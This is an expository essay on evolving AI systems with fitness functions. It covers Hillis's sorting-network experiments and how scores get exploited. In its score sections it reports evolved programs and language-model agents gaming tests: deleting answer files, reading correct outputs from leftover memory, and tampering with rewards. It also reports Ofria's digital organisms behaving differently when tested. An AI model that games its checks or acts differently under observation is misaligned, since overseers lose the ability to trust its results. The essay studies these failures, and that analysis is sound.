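# Evolving AI systems with a fitness function, without understanding how they work inside

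## How evolutionary search works, and the claim that it needs no understanding

Evolutionary search uses a computer to find a design by trial and selection. A person supplies a rule that scores any candidate design on how well it performs, and a way of making altered copies of a candidate. The computer then makes a large population of candidates, scores every one, replaces the poor ones with altered copies of the good ones, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the population usually holds designs far better than anything in the first batch. The best-known branch, the genetic algorithm, goes back to the work of the computer scientist John Holland in the 1960s.

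This procedure doesn't require anyone to know how the winning design works. That is convenient in most engineering, but it seems much more important for artificial intelligence, because nobody can say in detail how intelligence works, and a method that didn't need that knowledge would remove a large obstacle to building it. Natural evolution produced human intelligence with no designer who understood it, which gives some reason for hope. But "without understanding" is imprecise, because a person who runs such a search may know a great deal about some parts of it and nothing about others.

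### The loop and its terms

The whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
population = many candidates, random or copied from known designs
repeat:
    for each candidate in population:
        system = build(candidate)
        score[candidate] = fitness(system)
    parents = the candidates with the better scores
    population = varied copies of the parents
until a score is high enough or the budget runs out
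```

One pass through the loop is called a generation. The rule called `fitness` is the fitness function, or score, which turns a candidate's behaviour into the number that determines whether the candidate stays. One test of one candidate is called an evaluation. People usually measure how much computation a search takes in evaluations, because running and testing candidates tends to take most of the computer's time.

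The computer can store a candidate in a different form from the one it tests. For example, it can store a wiring diagram as a string of digits, which the line with `build` turns into a circuit. The storage format and the rule for building the system from it make up the encoding. In terms borrowed from biology, the stored string is the genotype and the working system is the phenotype. Variation means making new candidates from old ones, through mutation, which changes a single parent at random, or recombination, which joins parts of two. Some recent systems replace the random change with language-model mutation, in which a large language model rewrites a candidate program.

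A search can fail in ways that are easier to see on a fitness landscape, a terrain where each point is a possible candidate, its height is its score, and its neighbours are one variation away. Selection pushes the population uphill, but the population may end up on a local peak, a candidate that no single variation improves although much better candidates exist elsewhere. A score may also be deceptive, meaning that it rises along paths that lead away from the goal. Both are problems with the process, the search procedure that a person writes. The product is the system that comes out of the search, and it can be far more complicated than the eight lines of that procedure.

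Most present-day AI systems come from gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, rather than from evolutionary search. Gradient descent computes how the error would change with each of the network's parameters, then adjusts all of them slightly at once in the direction that reduces the error. This requires access to the inside of the system and an error that changes smoothly as the parameters change. Evolutionary search requires only a score for each candidate, so it can work on things that have no slope to compute, such as a list of program steps, but it gets much less information from each trial. The systems that either method produces can be hard to understand, because in both cases a person writes a short procedure and receives a system that nobody designed in detail.

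### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person using only typed questions. He wished to admit machines that work even though their engineers cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". He then restricted the test to digital computers, for the unrelated reason that he could find no neat way to exclude a human being grown from a single cell.

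Turing returned to such a method near the end of the paper, this time to save labour. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write a program able to pass the test, if they threw nothing away. He thought it better to write a program for a child's mind and educate it. He didn't expect anyone to find a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to build one, see how well it learned, then build another and compare. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes in the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. The process is the loop described above, with a person as the fitness function and a population of one or two machines.

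Turing expected the teacher of such a machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He also expected his process to run much faster than evolution, partly because the experimenter is not restricted to random mutations. Someone who can trace the cause of a weakness, he wrote, can probably think of the change that will cure it. He was willing to accept the teacher's ignorance, but he expected part of the speed to come from understanding.

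### What Hillis called seductive

W. Daniel Hillis, co-founder of the parallel-computer company Thinking Machines, best captured the appeal of building AI without understanding it. Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, was discussing emergence, in which a whole shows order that is hard to find in the rules for its parts, as when water molecules form a snowflake. In the same way, a large enough network of artificial neurons might begin to think. Hillis called this idea seductive because it offered the possibility of "constructing intelligence without first understanding it".

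Hillis then retracted most of this. He wrote that the concept of emergence alone gives a builder no guidance on how to construct such a system and no insight into why it would work. He thought a builder might manage without the details but would probably have to understand some of the principles. The builder would need to find out how much information the system must store (Hillis guessed a billion bits, give or take two orders of magnitude), how fast it must access that information, and which senses and movements it needs.

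Hillis argued that a little understanding can achieve a lot, and he took an example from physics. The equations of fluid flow are mostly too hard to solve, but a computer can produce lifelike whirlpools by simulating billions of crude particles that all move at one speed along a hexagonal grid and bounce like billiard balls. The particles have little in common with real molecules except that their collisions conserve energy and particle number, but that is enough. Hillis added that the physicists who built this model knew a lot about fluids and used that knowledge to decide which features to keep.

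By 1992 the claim had reached a popular readership. The subtitle of Holland's *Genetic Algorithms*, in *Scientific American*, described programs that solve complex problems "even their creators do not fully understand". This refers to not understanding the problem, whereas Turing and Hillis had written about not understanding the solution. Hillis's second example, a program that evolved ways of sorting numbers, shows the difference.

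### Sorting sixteen numbers

A sorting network sorts numbers by following the same steps whatever the numbers are. A network for sixteen numbers can be drawn as sixteen parallel lines, each carrying one number from left to right. At fixed places, a link called an exchange compares the numbers on two lines and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Because the steps never change, engineers can build the network directly into hardware, and they want it to have as few exchanges as possible.

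Four lines need five exchanges: 1 with 3, 2 with 4, 1 with 2, 3 with 4, then 2 with 3. After the first two exchanges, the smallest number is on line 1 or 2, and the largest is on line 3 or 4. The next two send the smallest to line 1 and the largest to line 4, and the last puts the middle two numbers in order.

Sixteen lines are much harder. *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (Hillis, 1990) recounts how people twice wrongly thought the smallest network had been found. In 1962 Bose and Nelson gave a general method that needed 65 exchanges and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later Batcher, and independently Floyd and Knuth, got it down to 63, which many people again thought was the minimum. In 1969 Shapiro found a network with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60.

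Designing sorting networks suits evolutionary search because a computer can test each network completely. A network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers, a theorem known as the zero-one principle. A complete test of a network with sixteen inputs therefore takes 65,536 sequences, rather than the roughly 21 trillion orderings of sixteen different numbers.

Hillis saw that he could search either among working networks for a short one or among short sequences of exchanges for one that sorts well. He rejected the first approach because almost any mutation breaks a working network, so nearly every new candidate would fall outside the search space. The second approach avoids this problem because mutating a short sequence produces another short sequence.

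He modeled his encoding on animal chromosomes, which come in pairs. Each candidate had two lists of 60 exchanges. At each position, the finished network got the exchanges from both lists, or just one if they were the same. A network could therefore have from 60 to 120 exchanges, which let the search pass through longer networks on its way to shorter ones.

The score was the share of test cases that a network sorted correctly, which Hillis could estimate from a random sample. Because this gives partial credit, the search can favor better networks long before any of them sorts everything. But the score can also be misleading. According to Wolfram Science, allowing a network to fail even one of the sequences of 0s and 1s greatly reduces the number of exchanges it needs, so a network can score almost perfectly and still be far from a working sorter.

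In each generation the computer scored the whole population, removed the worse half and bred the survivors. For each pair of chromosomes, it joined the front of one to the back of the other at a random cutting point, and it randomly altered about one site in a thousand. The candidates occupied a two-dimensional grid and mated with near neighbours, since Hillis had found that this worked better than random pairing. With 65,536 candidates and up to 5,000 generations, the longest runs required about 330 million evaluations. At the speeds Hillis gives for a typical experiment, 100 to 1,000 generations a minute, such a run would have taken less than an hour.

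The best network had 65 exchanges, which equalled Bose and Nelson's figure from 1962.

That score doesn't reward short networks, and Hillis traced their brevity to the encoding. A candidate whose two copies differ at some position may depend on both exchanges. Its offspring inherit only one of them from that parent, so they often lack an exchange they need. A candidate with two matching copies passes on the same exchange every time, and matching copies give short networks. Someone who looked only at the fitness function would not guess that the search favored networks with fewer exchanges.

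### Why it helped to let the tests evolve

Hillis found two kinds of waste in the runs. First, the search got stuck on local peaks. A few good solutions appeared early and spread until each dominated a region of the grid, and crosses between them failed along the borders where they met. After that, the population usually stopped improving. Second, the tests became too easy. After the first few generations, almost every surviving network passed most of them, so the computer was spending its time on tests that no longer separated good networks from better ones.

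To fix this, Hillis added a second population made of test cases, which he called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 inputs at a point on the same grid, and its score was the number of those inputs that the network at that point failed to sort. The networks in turn got their scores from the parasites beside them.

Suppose that a network with a single flaw has taken over a region. Under fixed tests, it stays on its local peak because the flaw shows up in few cases and every small change makes things worse. Once the tests evolve, any group of inputs that exposes the flaw scores well against every copy of that network, so the group multiplies. The network's score falls, and a network without the flaw now does better, even if it sorts fewer inputs overall. In *The two-dimensional landscape of evolution*, part of a 2016 Web of Stories interview, Hillis said that the test cases shrink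 the hill under a nearly perfect sorter until the population has to move to the next one. Runs with fixed tests tended to get stuck after a few hundred generations, while runs with evolving tests showed no such tendency after tens of thousands.

The same arrangement also solved the problem of wasteful testing. Only inputs that expose weaknesses survive in large numbers, so testing each network on a few of them is enough in each generation. Passing those few tests doesn't prove that a network is correct, so a finished network must still be tested on all 65,536 sequences.

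With evolving tests, the best network had 61 exchanges, one more than Green's. Hillis reports that these runs were consistently better and faster, but he doesn't say how many runs there were or how much their results varied, so the improvement from 65 to 61 compares only the best result from each setup. The missing statistics matter less because the mechanism is plausible, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

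### What Hillis put in by hand

Most of the best networks for sixteen lines open with the same 32 exchanges. Hillis gave that opening to every initial candidate, in both copies, and filled only the remaining positions at random. If the opening survived into his best network, the search contributed 29 exchanges, compared with the 28 Green had needed.

We can roughly estimate how much seeding the opening helped. Hillis's encoding uses 8 bits per exchange, so a list of 60 exchanges takes 480 bits. Seeding set 256 of those bits and left 224, which allow about 10^67 possible lists. That is still far too many to try one by one, but it is smaller than the full space by a factor of about 10^77. Mutation could undo the opening, so Hillis chose where the search began but did not restrict it to lists with that opening. The difference is probably small, because mutation changed only one site per thousand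 and selection acted against most changes to an opening that worked.

He also took the minimum length from the known record, setting it at 60 exchanges so that a candidate with two matching copies could equal Green's network. A sorter with 59 exchanges could have appeared only as a list of 60 with one exchange that did nothing. The zero-one principle also came from earlier mathematicians, as did the knowledge that 60 was worth aiming for.

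Later searches have kept the habit. The opening now has a name, the Green filter, and Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2016), in *Sorting Networks*, describe fixing the first few layers of a network as common practice among people looking for better ones. (A layer is a set of exchanges that can run at the same moment.)

Evolutionary searches have also matched Green's 60-exchange network for sixteen lines. Codish and colleagues credit Choi and Moon with finding 60-exchange networks by a genetic algorithm. Valsalam and Miikkulainen (2011), in *Evolving Minimal-Size Sorting Networks*, also reached 60 with an evolutionary search that built symmetry into its candidates, and they beat the existing records for 17, 18, 19, 20 and 22 lines. The April 2025 version of Dobbelaere's list of records, *Smallest and fastest sorting networks for a given number of inputs*, still gives 60 for sixteen lines,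 but the proved lower bound is 57, so 60 may not be the minimum. Harder (2020) established the minimum for 11 and 12 lines. *Optimal sorting networks*, a page of open problems that its author last checked in August 2026, lists every size from 13 lines upward as unsolved.

Evolutionary search now leads for larger networks. Dobbelaere's own program, which he presents in *SorterHunter* as an evolutionary approach, holds the size records for networks of 18 to 29 lines. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a less successful attempt, in which an AI research agent spent more than two and a half hours in October 2026 trying to shorten the 31-line network. At one point the agent froze the first 60 exchanges and searched over the rest, much as Hillis had seeded his first 32. It matched the 180 exchanges it had set out to beat but did not improve on them.

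### The process, the parts and the reason

Hillis wrote in the 1988 essay that he did not understand in detail how the sorting programs arose or how they worked. If the simulation had failed, he "would have had very little idea about how to fix it". He supposed that if a similar process ever produced an emergent intelligence, its makers would understand similarly little about it.

This confession covers several kinds of ignorance, and a person can have one without the others. A person may understand the process (the search procedure and how it behaves), the product's parts (what each one is and does), or the reason the product works (why those parts in that arrangement give that result).

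Hillis understood the process better than he suggested. He had written it, so he knew its rules completely, though he could not track tens of thousands of candidates through thousands of generations. The 1990 paper is largely about how he fixed disappointing runs. He saw that the population was stuck and that the tests had stopped being useful, and he changed the scoring to deal with both. The work required a good grasp of how populations behave and knowledge of sorting, which went into the encoding and the opening, but it did not require an explanation of any particular network. *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms*, a sceptical essay, accepts that such methods "may save conceptual labor" in some tasks but denies that they have any advantage in deliberate, long-term design. Hillis did not have to work out the second half of a sorting network himself, but he still had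 to work out how to pose the problem.

Each exchange in a sorting network compares two numbers and swaps them if they are out of order, and a 61-exchange network fits on half a page. An engineer with a list of the exchanges can copy the network, etch it into a chip and run it. A computer can even prove that the network sorts correctly, without explaining why, by testing all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones. That test is enough because of the zero-one principle, which says that a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any numbers, so the proof still depends on understanding something about sorting in general. Few other products have a theorem that reduces all their possible inputs to a list short enough to check.

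In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, from the same 2016 interview, Hillis said that he could see every line of the evolved programs but could not explain why they sorted perfectly. He suggested that there may be no such explanation. People understand things by arranging them into causes and effects, he argued, and some things are too complicated for that. He gave the roundworm *C. elegans* as a parallel, saying that biologists know each of its few hundred neurons and all their connections but cannot explain how the system works.

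It is hard to tell from outside whether a network has no explanation or whether nobody has found it yet, and Green's hand-made network from 1969 is a reason not to give up early. Sergeev (2018), in *Some comments on the structure of the best known networks*, knew of no publication that analysed its structure, and supplied an analysis in a few pages. The first 32 exchanges form four rounds, and every line takes part in each round. A line wins a round if it receives the larger number. After the four rounds, if one line has won every round that another line won, its number is at least as large as the other's. One line has no wins and holds the smallest number, four lines have one win, six have two, four have three, and one has four wins and holds the largest number.

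The network next sorts the four one-win lines and the four three-win lines, using 5 exchanges for each group. The six middle numbers of the final order must then be among eight candidates: the six two-win lines, the largest of the one-win group and the smallest of the three-win group. Sorting these eight takes 16 exchanges because part of their order is already known. The best known network for eight numbers in arbitrary order needs 19. Two final exchanges join the groups, for a total of 32 + 10 + 16 + 2 = 60.

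That is the kind of explanation Hillis wanted, and it lets a reader see which exchanges could change places. But it explains a network built by a person, who may well have assembled it in those stages. Sergeev notes that the 60-exchange networks found by computer have a different structure, with a much reduced orderly opening, and he does not explain them. Still, the sixteen-line network on Dobbelaere's list came from an independent computer search, and its last three layers are identical to those of Green's hand-built network.

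Knowing why a method works also lets people extend it to other cases. Batcher understood how to merge two sorted lists with a fixed set of exchanges, and his method works at any size. Two 16-line sorters with 60 exchanges each, combined with a 65-exchange Batcher merge, sort 32 lines with 185 exchanges. Dobbelaere's evolutionary search found a 32-line network that also has 185 exchanges but needs fewer layers than this construction does when both sorters are Green's network. The list has no 32-line network with fewer exchanges.

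## The score: what it rewards and what it leaves out

Hillis's goal was easy to score because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is, and a computer can check one. People who want to evolve a robot that walks well, or a program that thinks, have no such definition, so they have to choose a number to stand in for the goal. The search then raises that number, whether or not the robot walks better or the program comes closer to thinking.

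### What a usable score needs

Suppose an engineer wants to evolve a program that makes a four-legged robot walk. A computer can't calculate "walks well", so she needs a score it can calculate, such as the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. A modest search, with 1,000 candidates in each of 500 generations, takes 500,000 evaluations. If she watched and marked every robot herself, at thirty seconds each, she would need 174 days without sleep. A simulator that tests a candidate in a tenth of a second would take about 14 hours on one processor, so she will almost certainly use one and accept that its physics is only roughly right.

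The score also has to be repeatable. On simulated ground with random bumps, 1,000 equally good programs might each cover two metres on average, with luck typically adding or removing about half a metre. The best of them will seem to cover about 3.6 metres, but if the engineer breeds from it, its copies will average two again. She can average ten tests per candidate, which shrinks the typical error to about 16 centimetres but takes ten times as much computation. Or she can use the same bumps every time, which makes the score perfectly repeatable without extra tests but may give her a program that can cross only that one piece of ground.

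The score should also give partial credit. If a robot scores 1 for reaching a line ten metres away and 0 otherwise, every program in the first generation will probably score 0, since random programs make robots twitch and topple. Selection then has no differences in score to act on. Scoring by distance travelled solves this, because a robot that lurches forward thirty centimetres scores higher than one that falls where it stands.

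Choosing how to give partial credit can take real knowledge of the problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) followed 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs by language-model mutation. One of them wanted to cut a set of edges with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in many dimensions) as possible, but the search had stalled because the number of hyperplanes didn't show how close an attempt was to a solution. The mathematician warned against simply rewarding attempts that cut most of the edges, because in this sort of problem a 99% solution looks very different from a complete one, just as a nearly perfect sorting network can be far from a real one. The team settled on a heavy penalty for every missed edge, which let the search work through incomplete solutions while still ranking complete ones first.

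Finally, the score must be hard to raise in ways the engineer didn't intend, and this is a problem for her. If her search can change the robot's body as well as its program, the easiest way to cover some distance may be to grow very tall and fall over.

### What evolved instead

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, scoring each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or move like snakes. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that toppled over, and some added a somersault to go further (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, 2018). Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

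Peter Krcah later wanted creatures that jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into towers that never moved. He then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, which a tower cannot raise by standing still. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. The new top scorers were heavy blocks on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot, which had been the lowest block, swung high into the air.

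Programs exploit tests in the same way. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolution, scores a program by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program with a bug and tests that checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave it and every other candidate a perfect score.

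Robert Feldt's 1997 case would have been the most expensive to discover with real aircraft. He evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed the simulator's memory and rolled over to zero, which counted as no stress.

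Lehman and colleagues picked 32 of the 90 stories researchers sent in, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often this happens, though they think it is probably the most common way such searches surprise people. The stories do suggest that it happens because a search that proceeds by small changes tends to reach the wrong solution first when that solution is much simpler than the right one. For example, falling over requires height, whereas walking requires several joints to move in a coordinated rhythm.

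### The CUDA Engineer

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) describes a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI that evolves kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Language models rewrite a kernel, a check compares its output with that of a reference program, and the score is how much faster it runs. On 250 tasks from the KernelBench benchmark, the researchers reported 186 kernels that were at least as fast as the reference, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. A few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix, reportedly ran at least 50 times faster.

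Outsiders tried to confirm the speedups and failed. Within four days, Sakana issued a statement saying that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Scaling Intelligence Lab, the Stanford group behind the benchmark, lists a similar trick among the common ones. The kernel computes nothing but passes because the evaluation reads its output from memory that already holds the right answer.

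Seven months later the company published a more careful account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A revised system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks. Excluding the more than 80 tasks with flaws reduced the average to 1.49 times.

In two of their examples, a kernel performs its task correctly but owes its high score largely to a poor reference or a trivial task. One multiplies by a diagonal matrix 51 times faster than the reference, mostly because the reference is inefficient. The other runs 124 times faster than the reference on a long calculation that ends in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares adding up to one. Here the list has only one number, so its share is always 1, and the evolved kernel just outputs 1. The score measured speed against the reference,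 and nobody had checked that the reference was efficient or that the task required any computation.

The remaining 1.49 is still a real gain, so the search found both useful improvements and ways to exploit the benchmark. Someone who saw only the headline figure could not have told them apart.

### Why a stronger search finds more flaws

We can think of a score as the quality we want plus an error. Selecting the highest scores therefore favours candidates with high quality, but also candidates with large errors in their favour. Most errors are small and do little harm, but a loophole is a rare and huge error. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a loophole. A thousand independent candidates have about a 1% chance of including one that does, whereas a million are practically certain to. A single such candidate is enough to spread the loophole, because selection copies it.

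In an IBM study from October 2026, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues reviewed the logs of 600 runs of evolutionary search with language-model mutation and found this copying. One task was to schedule 300 transactions for the highest throughput. The baseline was the best of many independent attempts by the same model without evolution. The best evolved program scored 5.06 times as high, but it scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When Oved and colleagues gave credit only for schedules that included every transaction, the advantage fell to 1.02 times. In the worst run, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced.

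Better variation has much the same effect as more trials, because a language model can write in one step a trick that random changes would almost never produce. A mathematician in the AlphaEvolve study reported that the system had defined its own kind of list, in which "length" meant something else. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a simpler accident, in a search for programs that choose which entries a language model should keep in a limited memory. One program passed without making any selection, because the evaluator never checked that the number of entries kept was within the limit.

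The same effect occurs outside evolution. In an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, summarised in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), a large model stood in for true human judgement and a smaller one supplied the score. Optimising the smaller model's score at first raised the larger model's rating too, then lowered it. This happened both with gradient-based training and when the researchers sampled many answers and kept the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares methods that adjust a model's weights, select among its outputs or rewrite its instructions, and concludes that how far each method moves a system is not enough to rank them all by vulnerability.

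*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents, measuring the gap that reward hacking opened at each step of a long search. The gap did not reliably close, and the most severe cases often got worse, even though more search also finds more honest solutions and so could in principle reduce the cheating.

### Can a better evaluator fix it?

A flawed score can often be repaired. Sims, the GenProg researchers and Sakana all repaired theirs and got better results. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests language-model agents that use tools. Simple precautions in its test environment removed 87.7% of the cheating without lowering the rate of honest success. Oved and colleagues used two geometry tasks, whose evaluators already validated the output, as exploit-free controls.

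Those two tasks, circle packing and sorting networks, were easy to protect because the score directly measures what the mathematician wants, leaving the program nothing to misreport. In circle packing, the aim is to fit circles into a square. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a checker for a problem of this type takes the proposed centres, rejects anything malformed and calculates the radius itself. Such a score can still fail to guide the search, but a high score does indicate a good solution.

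When a score only approximates the goal, people may have to keep fixing it for a long time. William Punch and some physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a trusted model of the forces between them. The search produced an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, but the search then found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The designers of AlphaEvolve's interface added an automatic critic that looks for known loopholes before a run begins. It caught many, but exploits were still common.

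One could also add a second judge to the loop. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) has a separate AI agent read each high-scoring program and bar suspected cheats from becoming parents, so that a program with an inflated score doesn't take over the population. But the agent's judgment then becomes part of the fitness function, and cheats that fool it survive. Sakana's language-model checkers give some idea of the error rate. They judged kernels correctly 73% to 82% of the time, in tests on 30 kernels each, but they were looking for unintentional errors rather than cheats.

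*Harmony Harness* (2026) evolved the software that surrounds a coding model, scoring it on 30 tasks by whether the code it produced worked and resisted attack. The starting version scored 46.7 out of 100. One evolved version scored 100, so anyone relying on the score would have concluded that the security problem was solved, but its code was not secure. The paper also found that the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code, repeatedly produced versions with facts about the test set written into them.

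So the reply holds for goals that someone can define completely and check, and it gets weaker as the goal gets vaguer. Hillis's test cases help because they evolve to expose weaknesses, but they too need a rule for deciding which answers are right.

### What would one score to get intelligence?

General intelligence is a very vague goal. Scoring a single hard task is not enough to measure it, since chess programs beat every human but could do nothing else.

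Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed a much broader measure in 2007. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as a sum:

```
intelligence(agent) = sum over all environments E of  2^(-K(E)) × V(agent, E)
```

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count for more. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody can compute it, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure finds the shortest program. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness built a version that runs. It generates random programs, treats each as an environment, and averages the agent's reward over a large sample.

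This score is attractive as a fitness function because it needs no human judge and gives partial credit. An agent that learns only the simplest patterns scores above zero, and one that copes with harder environments scores higher. On Turing's imitation game, every candidate would score zero for a very long time.

The standard objection is that an agent can pass any finite set of tests without being general, in the extreme case by memorizing the answers. Drawing fresh environments each time prevents memorization, but the agent can still be narrow, because it can exploit regularities in whatever generates the tests. The weights in Legg and Hutter's sum add up to a finite total, so environments beyond some level of complexity contribute almost nothing, and an agent could fail all of them and still score close to the maximum.

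A defender can answer that the level may be very high, and that an agent small enough to evolve could not hold a separate trick for every environment below it. At some point, a general ability to learn becomes the most compact way to pass. This seems right if the tests contain no shortcuts, but people are bad at noticing shortcuts. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that were meant to learn, within their lifetimes, which objects were food and which were poison. Lehman and colleagues report that the best networks ignored most of what they could sense. The experimenters had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could score well by reversing whatever had happened last time. Shuffling the order fixed the problem, but only after someone had looked inside the networks and wondered why they had so few connections.

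### What the winner does outside the tests

Even a score with no loopholes measures only what a candidate does while it is being scored. Charles Ofria encountered this problem with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. He wanted to stop them from evolving faster replication, so he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received the inputs used in the test environment, and they replicated quickly everywhere else.

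Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. The organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so a fair share passed the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication in the real environment and removing any lineage whose replication sped up there. This remedy requires the designer to watch the system everywhere it will operate, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that for a general intelligence.

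Ofria's organisms had no goals in any ordinary sense. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what happens when the process produces a system that does have a goal, meaning that it searches through possible plans and picks those that rank highest by some standard represented inside it. The score used to choose the system is then separate from the goal the system uses to choose its actions, and the process never compares the two directly. It keeps whatever behaves well in the tests, and many different goals can lead to the same behaviour there. If every door in a training maze is red, a system that seeks doors and a system that seeks red things score the same, but in a building with blue doors and red furniture, the first would go to the doors and the second to the furniture.

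Hubinger and colleagues argue that selection favours simple substitutes for the intended goal, because they take less computation to pursue and less information to specify. They illustrate this with natural selection, which favours whatever spreads genes. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing her toe might slightly reduce her chances of reproducing twenty years later. A dislike of pain is far simpler to build in. People therefore want food, company and sex, which led to descendants in the conditions where those wants evolved. But people also use contraception, even when they understand that sex evolved for reproduction. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of people deciding not to have children, and they call evolution an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

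Quintin Pope thinks we should give the analogy no weight. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he mainly argues against the idea that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable while the methods that keep them safe stop working, but his reasoning also applies to goals. He points out that nobody today grew up in the ancestral environment. Each person's brain learns from scratch, from its own rewards and prediction errors. Ancient and modern humans are therefore two separate training runs on different data, rather than one system trained in one place and then used in another, as the contraception story seems to suggest. That makes it unsurprising that they behave differently.

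He adds that evolution had an odd structure. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion learning updates in twenty years, after which natural selection makes one small adjustment to the genes and nearly all that learning is lost. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to do three things that gradient descent on a single large network does not do: create an inner learner whose own reward leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

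*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that hardly any argument from precedent would survive if we had to discard every precedent whose mechanism differs from the case at hand. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* challenges the analogy by denying that there was a failure, since human intelligence has been a huge success by natural selection's measure. That is true so far, with eight billion people alive, but it mostly shows that the substitutes have worked until now.

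Pope seems right that contraception is a poor model of how a trained network handles new inputs. But the red-door argument doesn't depend on that comparison. It requires only a process that selects on behaviour and a set of tests on which several goals score equally well, and both are common. How often selection produces the wrong goal is an empirical question, and human history is one data point of doubtful relevance.

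Recent experiments on language models bear on this question indirectly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) studied coding tasks with a flawed grader and found that models visibly cheated only once they could also predict, when researchers probed them, what the grader would accept. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that learned to game easy evaluations and then became more likely to exploit different ones. In some cases they went on to tamper with the reward itself, without being trained to do so. So a system can learn something more general than one trick from a flawed score. But a system can know what a grader will accept whatever it is aiming at, and these experiments don't settle whether the models had acquired a goal.

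They also concern ordinary training of language models, which Pope was defending. His argument is a weaker defense of evolutionary search. Someone who evolves networks that then learn during their own lifetimes, as Ellefsen and colleagues did on a tiny scale, has built the two-level process Pope describes, in which the outer loop selects only on the final score. Scaling that up is the most literal way to get intelligence as nature did. The designer could still supervise the inner learners or write their rewards by hand, but she would then need to know which rewards lead to which goals, and the method was supposed to make that sort of understanding unnecessary.

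## How little a score tells the search, and how this scales

Even a fitness function with no loopholes returns only one number for each candidate. The number shows how well the candidate did, but not which of its parts were responsible, and a candidate with anything like intelligence would have a great many parts.

### The credit-assignment problem

Marvin Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, called this the credit-assignment problem. Suppose a program makes a million internal decisions in a game of chess and then wins. To learn from the win, it has to identify which decisions deserve the credit. Giving each decision a millionth of the credit works if the decisions contribute more or less independently, but Minsky thought such systems could solve only easy problems.

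He quoted Allen Newell, another founder of the field, who found it "extremely doubtful" that a win, loss or draw contained enough information for a program to learn anything in the time available. Newell wanted to break the game into goals and subgoals and reward whatever achieved each one, so that the program could learn many things from a single game.

Minsky's example of failure was a program by Richard Friedberg that tried to write other programs, each 64 instructions long, for a very simple simulated computer. One task was to compute the AND of two bits. Whenever a random program succeeded, its instructions became more likely to appear in later attempts. The method solved a few extremely simple problems, but it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed this partly on credit assignment. The method rewarded instructions one at a time, but an instruction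 is useful only in combination with others.

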